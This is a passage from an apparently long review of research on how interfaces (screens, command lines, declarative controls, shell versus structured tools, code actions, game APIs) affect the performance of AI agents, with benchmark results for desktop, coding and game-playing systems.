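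Some tasks strongly favoured one interface. One was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system, with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. The command-line agents created the pages, shapes and lines directly. The screen agents had to place and label each shape by hand, and ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing. Another task was to add four chapter labels to a recording in Audacity, an audio editor. All the screen agents did this through the menus, but the commands could not reliably write the labels into the project file.

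Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs of the best agent for each interface. On the command line, 93.8% of the failures came mainly from commands that were missing or did not work as described. A few were subtler, such as one in a FreeCAD task that asked for a sphere labelled "Planet". When a person adds a sphere through the graphical interface, FreeCAD automatically gives it the internal name "Sphere", and the person can then give it a visible label. The command-line agent used "Planet" as both the label and the internal name, so the checking script could not find an object called "Sphere".

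To see how much the missing commands mattered, Zhou and colleagues repaired the tools. A coding agent read the checking scripts and listed every property of a saved file that they test. The original commands could reliably produce only 37.6% of these. The agent then added or fixed commands until the tools could produce all of them, and updated the instructions. With the repaired tools, GPT-5.5 passed 69.3%:

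| Type of work | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Original commands, GPT-5.5 | Repaired commands, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |

The 69.3% is an upper bound because the coding agent that made the repairs could see exactly what the tests would check, whereas a developer building a command line for Audacity has to guess what its users will want. On new tasks, some of the commands an agent needed would probably be missing again. The figure therefore estimates how much complete coverage could have helped GPT-5.5 on these tasks, and a stronger model might do better with the same tools. GPT-5.5 still failed about three tasks in ten with the repaired tools, and its scores on documents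 and spreadsheets fell, so coverage alone is not enough.

Zhou and colleagues banned free programming because they wanted to compare interfaces rather than coding ability. This kept agents from writing a short script to edit the file, as a coding agent normally would. *OpenComputer* allowed such scripts in a smaller comparison, on tasks chosen to suit the command line. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run scripts and edit files directly, but it passed fewer tasks than two screen agents, which passed 75.2% and 73.0%. Claude Code was faster, averaging 141 seconds against their 288 and 622. On slides, though, Gandhi and colleagues found that the agent with access to files and code did much better, so the ranking depends on the tasks and the models.

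An agent that can use both interfaces can also combine them, which neither of Zhou and colleagues' two groups could do. *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that call for both, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to fill in an insurance form with a Chinese name. The agent's typing tool could not enter the characters and pasting them failed, so the agent used a shell command to send the keystrokes to the form. Later it went back to the mouse to drag a puzzle piece into place, a check to keep out bots. In another run it had to change a dozen desktop settings and provide screenshots as evidence. It changed most of the settings with a single loop in the shell and used the screen mainly for the screenshots.

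### Naming the control instead of the path to it

The studies so far either gave the agent a library or replaced the screen with commands. Wang, Li and Chen (2026), in *From Imperative to Declarative*, keep the graphical interface but let software do most of the clicking. They argue that graphical interfaces are built on assumptions about human memory and perception. Designers spare people from recalling commands, and they assume people can quickly correct their actions by eye. For example, a person dragging a scrollbar adjusts the mouse several times a second and can see at once when to stop.

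Language models can work without the menus but are poor at this kind of correction. Wang and colleagues estimate that each round of looking at the screen and acting takes ten seconds or more, and the models they tested often misread the screen. They therefore have the model decide what to do, which they call policy, and have ordinary software find and operate the controls, which they call mechanism. They call the resulting layer the Declarative Model Interface (DMI). A declarative command states the desired result, unlike an imperative command, which lists the steps.

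To make the background of every slide blue, an agent normally opens the Design tab, then Format Background, then Solid Fill, then Fill Color, and clicks Blue and Apply to All. With DMI it writes:

```
visit(["Blue", "Apply to All"])
```

In the working system, the model identifies each control by number instead of by name. It can use three kinds of command. Access commands go to a control and click it or type into it. State commands set a control to a given condition, such as a scrollbar at 80%. Observation commands return a control's contents as text, so the agent can read a spreadsheet cell even if the screen shows only part of it.

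DMI needs a map of the program before it can do this. Like LUMOS, it uses the operating system's accessibility labels. An automated script clicks on one control after another and records which new controls appear. The map is a graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), where the nodes *V* are controls and each link in *E* means that clicking one control reveals another.

The same control in the graph can have different effects depending on the route taken to it. In Word, for example, the same blue square appears under font colour, outline colour and underline colour, and does something different in each place. Giving each route its own copy of the square removes the ambiguity, because each copy then has exactly one path. But if *d* routes lead to a group of *s* controls, separate copies add (*d* − 1) × *s* nodes, and groups inside other groups multiply the total. DMI therefore copies only small groups and stores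 each large group once, with a reference from every place that leads to it. To choose a control in a group stored this way, the model gives both the control and the reference.

The model then receives a shortened list of about 1,000 to 2,000 controls, which takes 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, and it can request more. When it names a control, the software works out the path from the current screen and does the clicking. The software retries if a menu loads slowly and tells the model if a control is disabled. If DMI has no command for an action, such as drawing freehand, the agent can still use the mouse.

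Wang and colleagues added DMI to UFO-2, Microsoft's agent framework for Windows, and tested it on 27 tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, running each task three times. With DMI, the success rate rose from 44.4% to 74.1% for GPT-5 and from 17.3% to 43.2% for the much weaker GPT-5-mini. Successful GPT-5 runs took 4.6 model calls on average with DMI, down from 8.2 without it. In more than 61% of the successful GPT-5 runs with DMI, the task itself took only one call, in addition to the three that UFO-2 always makes. Most of the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the task or the purpose of a control, rather than from trouble navigating menus.

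These gains are large, but they come from few tasks. Wang and colleagues also left out the scripting interface that Office already has, because most programs lack one. So DMI beat clicking, but it may not beat code such as the three lines that change a slide title. Mapping each program took less than three hours of computing and about a day and a half of human work, and the map is valid for only one version of the program. The method doesn't work well on web pages because they change too often.

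The case for DMI also depends on how well models use screens, which has improved since GPT-5 came out in 2025. Aggarwal and Welleck gave recent Gemini Flash models the same operations either as buttons on a screen or as text commands. The tasks were finding a way through a building and marking objects in videos and 3D scans. In four comparisons, the scores differed by at most four points, and the screen version scored higher in two. If the same trend holds for office software, DMI's advantage in accuracy will shrink, although DMI may still save time.

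### Why coverage matters more than instructions

All three studies gave agents more information about the interface, in case they were failing because they didn't know it, and found little benefit. Wu and colleagues gave agents the official documentation of each program. One of four models improved, by 1.4 points, and the other three got slightly worse, perhaps partly because the extra pages contained irrelevant details or described other versions. Zhou and colleagues added the exact menus and dialogs to the instructions for 176 screen tasks. Success rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, although the agent finished about a fifth faster. Wang and colleagues gave agents their map of the controls without the commands that use it. The weaker GPT-5-mini gained about six points, but GPT-5 did slightly worse than with no map at all, so the stronger models' improvement came from the commands.

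But a command-line interface helps an agent only if it includes the commands the task needs. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, missing commands accounted for 98.7% of CLI-Anything's failed tasks. For the programs that both systems covered, ANIS had more than 20 times as many commands. CLI-Anything's low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether command lines suit agents. Aggarwal and Welleck's result fits this explanation, because the difference almost disappeared when both interfaces offered the same operations.

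Human interfaces are also more complete, an advantage unrelated to how people think. Audacity's menus include nearly everything that a user can do in the program, whereas a new command line starts with no commands. That favours a layer like DMI, which handles common actions and leaves the screen available for the rest. In Wang and colleagues' tests, every task that an agent could solve by clicking remained solvable after they added DMI. Full coverage is also getting easier to achieve, since a model now needs only about a day to build an interface like the ones ANIS produces.

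Much of what makes software easier for people also makes it easier for agents. The QGIS results are the best evidence, since the developers had no reason to favour language models. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing versions of a small word processor that have the same functions and differ only in screen design. It starts from ten well-known rules for designing human interfaces and finds that several apply to agents unchanged, including consistent controls, options that users can recognise rather than remember, and protection against mistakes. Others need additions, because an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can miss a message that appears briefly, and it may not know what an icon means without a label.

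With all the additions, the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, rose from 13% to 59%. Most people who compared the two designs rated them as equal, but they only looked at screenshots. The experimenters chose tasks that depended on the parts of the screen they had changed, so the gain on ordinary tasks would probably be smaller.

People and agents differ more in how they see results. Someone who turns a chair in Blender sees immediately whether it faces the table, so the developers had little reason to add a command that returns this information as text. An agent working through a library needs such a command, and a human programmer could use it too.

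In all of these studies, the agents used screens, library calls and named commands, which a competent person can read. The experiments can therefore show that agents benefit from improvements to readable interfaces, but not whether they would do better still with unreadable ones. They also did not measure how easily people could check the agents' work, such as whether mistakes are easier to find in a record that says `visit(["Blue", "Apply to All"])` than in a longer list of six clicks.

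## Experiments with coding agents: special commands, the plain shell and code

In the desktop experiments, command lines failed mostly because commands were missing. Coding agents rarely have that problem, because they can search, edit and run almost anything from a shell. Special commands therefore add few new abilities, so comparing them with the plain shell shows whether the form of the commands matters by itself.

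Many of these comparisons use SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 Python projects. The agent reads an issue, edits the project's code, and succeeds if the code passes tests it has not seen. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 of these tasks, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 that people checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

### Commands made for a language model

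Yang, Jimenez and colleagues argued in *SWE-agent* (2024) that language models are a new kind of software user and would benefit from their own interfaces, as programmers benefit from code editors. They called such an interface an agent-computer interface. With only a Linux shell, the models of the time struggled to change a few lines in the middle of a file, and the shell gave no warning when an edit broke the code.

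SWE-agent kept the shell and added four things:

- **Search.** `find_file` looks for file names, while `search_file` and `search_dir` look for text. They return a short summary, and if there are more than 50 matches they ask for a narrower search instead.
- **Viewing.** `open` shows up to 100 numbered lines of a file, and other commands scroll or jump to a line.
- **Editing.** `edit 404:407` replaces those four lines with new text and then shows the result.
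- **A syntax check.** A linter, which looks for errors in code without running it, examines each edit. If the edit introduces a serious error, such as wrong indentation, SWE-agent discards it and shows the model what went wrong.

With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the 300 Lite tasks and an agent with a plain shell solved 7.3%. De Masi cites this gain of 10.7 percentage points, but SWE-agent's prompt included a demonstration of a solved task and the shell agent's prompt did not. The gain was 7 points when both prompts included a demonstration, because the shell agent then solved 11.0%, and 9 points when neither did.

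Yang and colleagues also removed or changed one part at a time. Success fell to 10.3% without the edit command, to 15.0% without the syntax check, and to 12.7% when the viewer showed whole files. They also tried a search tool modelled on human code editors, which steps through the matches one by one. Success fell to 12.0% with this tool, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool. The agent tended to look at every match, which used up its budget, while a person would probably have stopped earlier.

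Agents still had trouble editing files with these commands. About half of the runs on the full benchmark included at least one edit that failed the syntax check. An agent starting an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance dropped to 57.2%. Much of SWE-agent's benefit therefore came from catching mistakes that the model made often and had trouble fixing.

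### The return of the plain shell

Two of the SWE-agent researchers, Kilian Lieret and John Yang, later built mini-SWE-agent, which drops all these commands. It runs whatever shell command the model writes and returns the output. According to SWE-bench, the agent was 100 lines of Python and solved 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in July 2025. SWE-bench now uses it for a "bash-only" leaderboard, named after the standard Linux shell, so that differences in score come from the models rather than the software around them.

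Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard uses the same shell-only agent for nearly all entries. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% on it in September 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are close to the maximum.

Agents with richer tools score about the same. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired a harder benchmark, on which Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of 642 tasks in Claude Code. They also ran three other models in mini-SWE-agent and in two agents with separate tools for reading, searching and editing, Pi and OpenCode. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code. The table compares results for the same model:

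| Model | Tasks | Shell only | Richer tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 82.6% | 76.4% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 85.8% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 93.1% | 95.1% (Claude Code), 93.4% (OpenCode) |
| GLM-5.3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 95.6% | 96.6% (Pi), 96.4% (OpenCode) |
| Kimi K3 | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 97.5% | 96.0% (Pi), 97.7% (OpenCode) |
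| Inkling | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 89.9% | 84.1% (Pi), 91.6% (OpenCode) |

The shell agent did better in the first two rows, from Vals AI, but this is weak evidence that richer tools hurt performance. Claude Code cost $0.67 per task with Opus 4.8 and the shell agent cost $1.92, so Claude Code may have stopped sooner. Scores from different leaderboards are even harder to compare. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* scores, for example, rose significantly after an upgrade to the agent software, the test environments and the token limits.

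To measure how much results vary by chance, Liu and Han ran the same model in the same agent twice on the 45 tasks that human annotators had rated hardest. Typically, 13% of the tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. Changing the agent altered the outcome of the same share of tasks, while changing the model altered 26%. Some combinations of agent and model showed larger differences, but these didn't consistently favor one agent. OpenCode trailed the other two agents by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't let the model continue when a long response was cut off. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led the shell agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but by less than 2 points on a much larger set.

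The choice of agent did change the cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive agent cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for the shell agent, mini-SWE-agent. But the shell agent isn't always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it needed so many more steps that it used the most tokens of the three.

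### Six designs with the same abilities

Complete agents differ in many ways besides their commands. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, built six designs that could do nearly the same things, so that they could test the form of the tools more directly:

- **Shell only** was the baseline.
- **Structured tools** added simple commands for searching, viewing part of a file, replacing text and creating a file.
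- **Plain-language search** added a tool that accepts a description of the code to find. A second copy of the model does the searching with ordinary shell commands.
- **Python** replaced the shell, so the agent wrote blocks of Python for every action.
- **Hypothesis tracking** added a place to record possible explanations of the bug and how likely each one seemed.
- **Scratchpad** added a place to write notes.

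They tested each design with the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B and two stronger models, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model attempted each of the 65 issues ten times per design, making 11,700 runs in total. Each model's success rate was similar across the six designs.

Consistency varied more. Xu and colleagues measured it with pass^*k*, the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If *c* out of *n* attempts succeeded, then

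pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these contain only successes. Pass^5 is therefore 56/252, or about 0.22, even though the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Pass^9 is stricter still. With ten attempts, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed, 0.1 if nine do, and 0 otherwise.

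| Pass^9 | Shell only | Structured tools | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.002 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 0.252 |

Structured tools were the only design that improved consistency for all three models, and they helped the weakest, Qwen, most. Its gain is roughly equivalent to going from one to six of the 65 tasks solved on every attempt. When Xu and colleagues increased the attempts to 30 per task, structured tools still raised Qwen's pass^9 from 0.027 to 0.087.

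The likely reason is the same one that made SWE-agent useful. In the plain shell, Qwen made about 3.1 tool-use errors per run, while the stronger models made about 0.4 and 0.5. Structured tools cut Qwen's broken edits from 1.64 per run to 0.19 and nearly eliminated its malformed commands. Its attempts to use the wrong file or directory increased, perhaps because the stricter tools reported mistakes that the shell would have let pass.

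With the plain-language search tool, agents found more of the relevant files but also more irrelevant ones. The tool had little effect on how much their final solutions varied. The hypothesis tracker and the scratchpad also had little effect. Models mostly used the scratchpad to repeat reasoning they would have written anyway, and seldom recorded more than one hypothesis.

Python saved the most steps and tokens. Xu and colleagues report that agents using it took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens than with the shell. These seem to be the largest savings rather than typical ones, because average steps fell by 40% for Qwen (from 77 to 46), 28% for Kimi (from 65 to 47) and 31% for Sonnet (from 80 to 55).

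Taking fewer steps saves tokens because the agent sends the whole history back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent produces 40,000 tokens of commands and results. If it takes 80 steps of 500 tokens each, the model processes 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 79) = 1.58 million tokens of history. If it takes 40 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the model processes 0.78 million.

The stronger models, Kimi and Sonnet, often combined several operations in one shell command. With structured tools, they tended to run these operations separately, which increased their input tokens by about 20%. Qwen combined operations less often and made fewer mistakes with the structured tools, so its input tokens fell by about a third.

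### Why code works as an action format

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed writing actions as Python under the name CodeAct. Agents at that time usually made one tool call per step, written as text or as JSON, a format for structured data. Suppose an agent has to change the title "Draft" to "Final" wherever it appears on the first slide of 200 decks. With separate calls, it has to read 200 titles and then make a further call for each one that needs changing. In Python, with the libraries loaded, it can write:

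```
for path in glob("decks/*.pptx"):
    prs = Presentation(path)
    title = prs.slides[0].shapes.title
    if title.text == "Draft":
        title.text = "Final"
        prs.save(path)
```

The loop repeats the work for every deck. The variables `prs` and `title` hold intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to read them and write them out again. The condition selects the next step without another call to the model. The agent can also use existing Python libraries, and when the code fails, Python's error message usually gives the line and the reason.

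Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that usually needed several tools. GPT-4 Turbo solved 74.4% of them with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and it took about two fewer turns with code than with text or JSON. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. On a separate test where each task needed only one call, GPT-4 Turbo did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%). Code therefore probably helped on the longer tasks because it let the model combine operations, not because the model was better at writing Python than JSON.

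Code helps only if the model writes it well. The best open model in the 2024 study solved 13.4% of the longer tasks with code and 15.9% with JSON. The Python design also lowered Qwen's already poor consistency. A programmer checking the agent's work can read these six lines more quickly than 200 tool calls, but the lines don't show which decks changed unless the agent also prints a list.

### Less need for tools, or more practice with the shell?

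Special commands gave GPT-4 Turbo a clear advantage over the shell, but recent models do about as well without them. Stronger models may need less help because they make fewer mistakes and can plan longer commands. Alternatively, recent models may do well with the shell because developers trained them heavily on it. The first explanation implies that future models should work well with almost any adequate interface, while the second implies that the best interface depends on what developers choose to train on.

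Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared three sizes of Nemotron-3, an open model family, and added a model from Mistral. Each worked either with a full set of tools, including the shell, or with the shell as its only way to work on files:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: all tools | Shell only | Terminal-Bench: all tools | Shell only |
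|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The results within the Nemotron family fit the first explanation. The smallest model solved fewer than half as many tasks without the tools, while the largest did slightly better without them and cost about half as much on SWE-bench Verified. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, though, so its smaller differences could be due to chance.

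Other results support the second explanation. Without the tools, the smallest Nemotron kept calling tools it had learned in training but that no longer existed, which ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs. Mistral Medium 3.5 was as good as the largest Nemotron on SWE-bench Verified with all the tools, but lost 23 points without them. General ability is therefore not enough to make a model good with the shell. Part of Mistral's loss may have come from losing the automatic checks that ran after edits, which were removed along with the tools.

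Studies that change the training show its effect more directly. In *CoTrace* (2026), a model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent before further training. After learning from examples of agent work, it solved 24.7% there, but 35.0% in the agent software that the researchers had developed alongside the model. In *DCAS* (2026), every base model's results varied less between agents than those of any fine-tuned model. Liu and Han cite losses of up to 29 points when fine-tuned models move to a different agent. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that removing file-editing actions from the training examples sharply lowered success on a set of easier SWE-bench tasks.

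Strong models seem to depend less on any one interface. When Liu and Han removed either the shell or the editing tools from Claude Code, the number of the 45 hard tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) warns that a model can overfit to one agent's tools but reports stable results for its own model across several agents. Neither result is conclusive, because a developer can produce this flexibility by training a model on many interfaces.

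A better experiment would take models of several sizes from one family, train half of each size on the shell and half on structured tools with equal practice, and test every model on both. For one size, let *S*(*a*, *b*) be the success rate after training on *a* and testing on *b*, with T for the tools and H for the shell. Then

advantage of tools = ½ [*S*(T, T) + *S*(H, T) − *S*(T, H) − *S*(H, H)]

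effect of practice = ½ [*S*(T, T) + *S*(H, H) − *S*(T, H) − *S*(H, T)]

Suppose a small model trained on special tools scores 40% with the tools and 15% with the shell, while the same model trained on the shell scores 30% with the tools and 25% with the shell. On average, the tools have a 15-point advantage, and training on an interface adds 10 points to the score with it. If stronger models need less special tooling, the tools' advantage should shrink as models get larger, even when models get equal practice with both interfaces. If training explains the trend, that advantage should stay about the same at every size, and practice should have a large effect even on the biggest models.

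All the models will have seen a lot of shell code in their original training, so the researchers should also test a version of the shell with invented command names and a short manual. A model that relies on familiarity would do much worse with the new names, while a more adaptable one would learn them from the manual. Each test would also need many tasks and repeated runs, because Liu and Han estimate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time.

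## How game-playing systems are connected to their games

Coding agents have all learned from human text, so it is hard to tell whether an interface works well for them because it is good or because it is familiar. Game-playing systems can learn much more from practice, and developers can connect them to the same game in very different ways. A program can receive the screen image and press keys, as a person does, or receive a list of everything in view and return named commands. The rules stay the same either way, so researchers can use games to see how much the connection matters.

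### AlphaStar: a list of units instead of a picture

In the strategy game StarCraft II, each player runs an economy and can command hundreds of units in real time. People see one part of the map through a movable camera, next to a small overview of the whole map. AlphaStar, a system that DeepMind announced in January 2019, worked from data instead of a picture. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes two of its inputs: a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with the type, owner, health and position of each, and grids of 128 by 128 cells that recorded map features such as height and visibility.

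The list left out whatever the game hides from a human player, but it included some facts that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades and how soon it can attack again.

AlphaStar's actions resembled tool calls. Each had a type, such as "move" or "build", and arguments for which units should act, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. This gave about 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at each step, mostly because AlphaStar could select any group of units. A player with 50 units can form 2<sup>50</sup> groups, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. If each group can go to any point on a 256 by 256 grid, a single type of action already allows more than 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible orders.

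No network could score every option separately, so AlphaStar chose one part of the action at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. Leaving out two minor arguments, the probability of an action is

P(action) = P(type) × P(delay | type) × P(units | type, delay) × P(target | type, delay, units)

A language model writes a sentence the same way, choosing each token based on the previous ones. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the method suits any domain with an API made of functions and typed arguments, which most software libraries have.

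### From the whole map to a camera

An early AlphaStar beat the professional players TLO and MaNa five games to none each in December 2018. It used an interface that showed every visible unit on the map at once, which DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (January 2019), calls the raw interface. The developers had left the camera out mainly to save computing, because camera moves can double or triple the number of actions in a game.

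DeepMind then trained a second version that had to move a camera. It was almost as strong as the first, and both passed 7,000 on DeepMind's internal rating scale, above its estimates for TLO and MaNa. In an exhibition match, MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version that had trained for only seven days. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than through speed or the raw interface.

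Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the replays and disagreed. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa averaged 270. But MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle, when nearly every action was a precise command. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 APM or more during its fastest five seconds of combat. Korzekwa found no human who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat.

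Korzekwa could make this comparison because the replays list each player's commands by name. A record of mouse movements and key presses would have been much harder to interpret. People could read what AlphaStar did even though its interface was unlike a person's.

The final version, from October 2019, had a camera and a stricter speed limit. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. According to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019), each action could count as up to three on the game's own counter, so the limit allowed up to 792 APM by the measure that players use. This version ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

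The camera filtered the list, so AlphaStar received only the owner, type and position of enemy units outside the view. It could still select its own units anywhere on the map. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Vinyals acknowledged that the system still perceived the game as numbers.

*AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a master's thesis by one of the system's designers, explains why the designers imposed human-like limits. Games interest researchers because people find their problems meaningful, and a program whose interface is very different from a human player's may be solving a different problem. In chess, for example, a limit of one microsecond per move would mostly test the program's efficiency and leave little time for planning. The designers also wanted the interface to suit neural networks and to produce lessons for other domains.

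DeepMind chose AlphaStar's camera interface to make its results comparable with human play, so that choice is weak evidence of what interface an AI system would choose for itself.

### What the limits cost

Vinyals and colleagues tested many of AlphaStar's features by changing one at a time. To reduce computation, they used a single map, one of the game's three races, and shorter training. They set the rating scale so that a bot that never acts scores zero. The game's built-in "very easy" bot scores 418, and its "elite" bot scores 603.

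| Speed limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference. Removing it lowered the agent's rating by 148 points, so the agent with the normal limit would beat the unlimited one in about two games out of three. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents spent more of their training perfecting small fights and less of it learning varied strategies. Longer training might have removed this disadvantage, but the result shows that a less restricted interface can make a system weaker if it draws training towards easy gains.

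The camera did lower an agent's win rate against the elite bot, from 96% to 87%. The agents compared had only learned to imitate human games and had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, so the gap could be different for fully trained agents. Fine-tuning an agent on games won by very strong players raised the win rate by the same amount, from 87% to 96%.

Human data mattered far more than either limit:

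| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Also a penalty for moving away from human-like actions | 1,400 |
| Also rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

When trained without human games, AlphaStar was weaker than the "very easy" bot. Many StarCraft strategies only work if a player completes a long series of steps, which an agent trying actions at random rarely does. To attack from the air, for example, a player has to construct the right buildings, produce the aircraft and control them well, and stopping partway leaves the player worse off than not trying. The agent trained without human games might have improved with more training, but AlphaStar's rating mostly shows what a system can do after it has learned how humans play.

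### OpenAI Five: reading the game through an API

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes, and beat the world champions in April 2019. According to OpenAI, the system read the state of the game from an API that the publisher, Valve, provides for bots. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes an input of about 16,000 values at each step. These values covered roughly what a human player could find out, but the system received them all at once, while a person has to click on units and menus.

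They say they did not use the picture because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have required many times as much computation.

An action consisted of a main command and up to three details: a short delay, a target unit, and a position on a nine-by-nine grid. With at most 30 main commands, 4 delays, 189 units and 81 positions, there were

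30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080

combinations. Most were impossible or meaningless at any given moment, and the average number actually available ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero.

Rules written by people controlled part of OpenAI Five's play: which abilities it improved, which items it bought, which of those it kept ready for use, and where it sent the courier that delivers items. Berner and colleagues gave the system a small set of actions at first and added more over time, and it became superhuman before they had replaced these rules.

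Adding an action was risky because the system might use it badly at first, quickly learn never to use it, and miss the situations where it helps. One such action was "buyback", which lets a player pay to bring a dead hero back into the game. When the researchers gave the system control of buyback all at once, it used buyback worse than the old rules had. It then adapted its whole strategy to games in which every hero misused buyback, and its overall skill fell. The researchers later avoided this problem by introducing new actions in a small share of games and slowly raising that share.

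A system that has practised with one set of tools may therefore reject a better tool because its first attempts go badly. An agent may likewise keep using a shell because of its training, even if developers offer it a better tool.

Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five learned to play without imitating human games. The only human data was the items that players usually buy, which the researchers used to vary purchases during training. But they also rewarded the system for results that players agree are good, such as earning gold and destroying towers. In a small test without these extra rewards, the system still learned to beat a scripted bot but needed much more practice.

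### Minecraft through keys and through code

In Minecraft, players dig up materials in a world made of blocks and combine them into tools and buildings. Researchers have connected agents to the game through several kinds of interface.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, built an agent that played Minecraft using the screen image, a mouse and a keyboard. Many people post videos of themselves playing the game, but the videos don't record which keys they pressed. The researchers therefore collected about 2,000 hours of play with the keys recorded, trained a network to infer the keys from the video, and used it to label about 70,000 hours of online footage. After imitating this footage and practising through reinforcement learning, VPT could make a diamond pickaxe, which can take a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The agent could learn from the videos because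 it used the same interface as the people in them and could take the same actions.

DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). Researchers often compare it with VPT, but DreamerV3 had an easier interface. Besides the image, it received a count of the items it was carrying, and it could make a tool with one named action. VPT had to open a menu and drag the materials into place with the mouse. Comparing their results therefore doesn't show how much harder Minecraft is without human data.

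Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues presented in a 2023 paper of the same name, used code. GPT-4 wrote short JavaScript programs that called Mineflayer, a library that programmers had made for controlling Minecraft characters, and some helper functions from the researchers. If the character already has sticks, fuel and the necessary equipment, a program for making an iron pickaxe looks roughly like this:

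```
await mineBlock(bot, "iron_ore", 3);
await smeltItem(bot, "raw_iron", "coal", 3);
await craftItem(bot, "iron_pickaxe", 1);
```

These three lines replace thousands of key presses and are much easier to check. When a program worked, Voyager stored it with a description so that it could find the program later and call it from a new one. Researchers in program synthesis call this library learning. Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many different items as earlier language-model agents, and its progress levelled off in tests without the stored programs.

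The Mineflayer library also found paths around obstacles and reported which blocks were nearby, so GPT-4 never had to steer or interpret an image. Without image input, the version of Voyager in the paper could not check whether a house it had built looked right. Voyager created new tools by combining functions that people had written, in a human-designed programming language.

### Why general game agents use a keyboard and mouse

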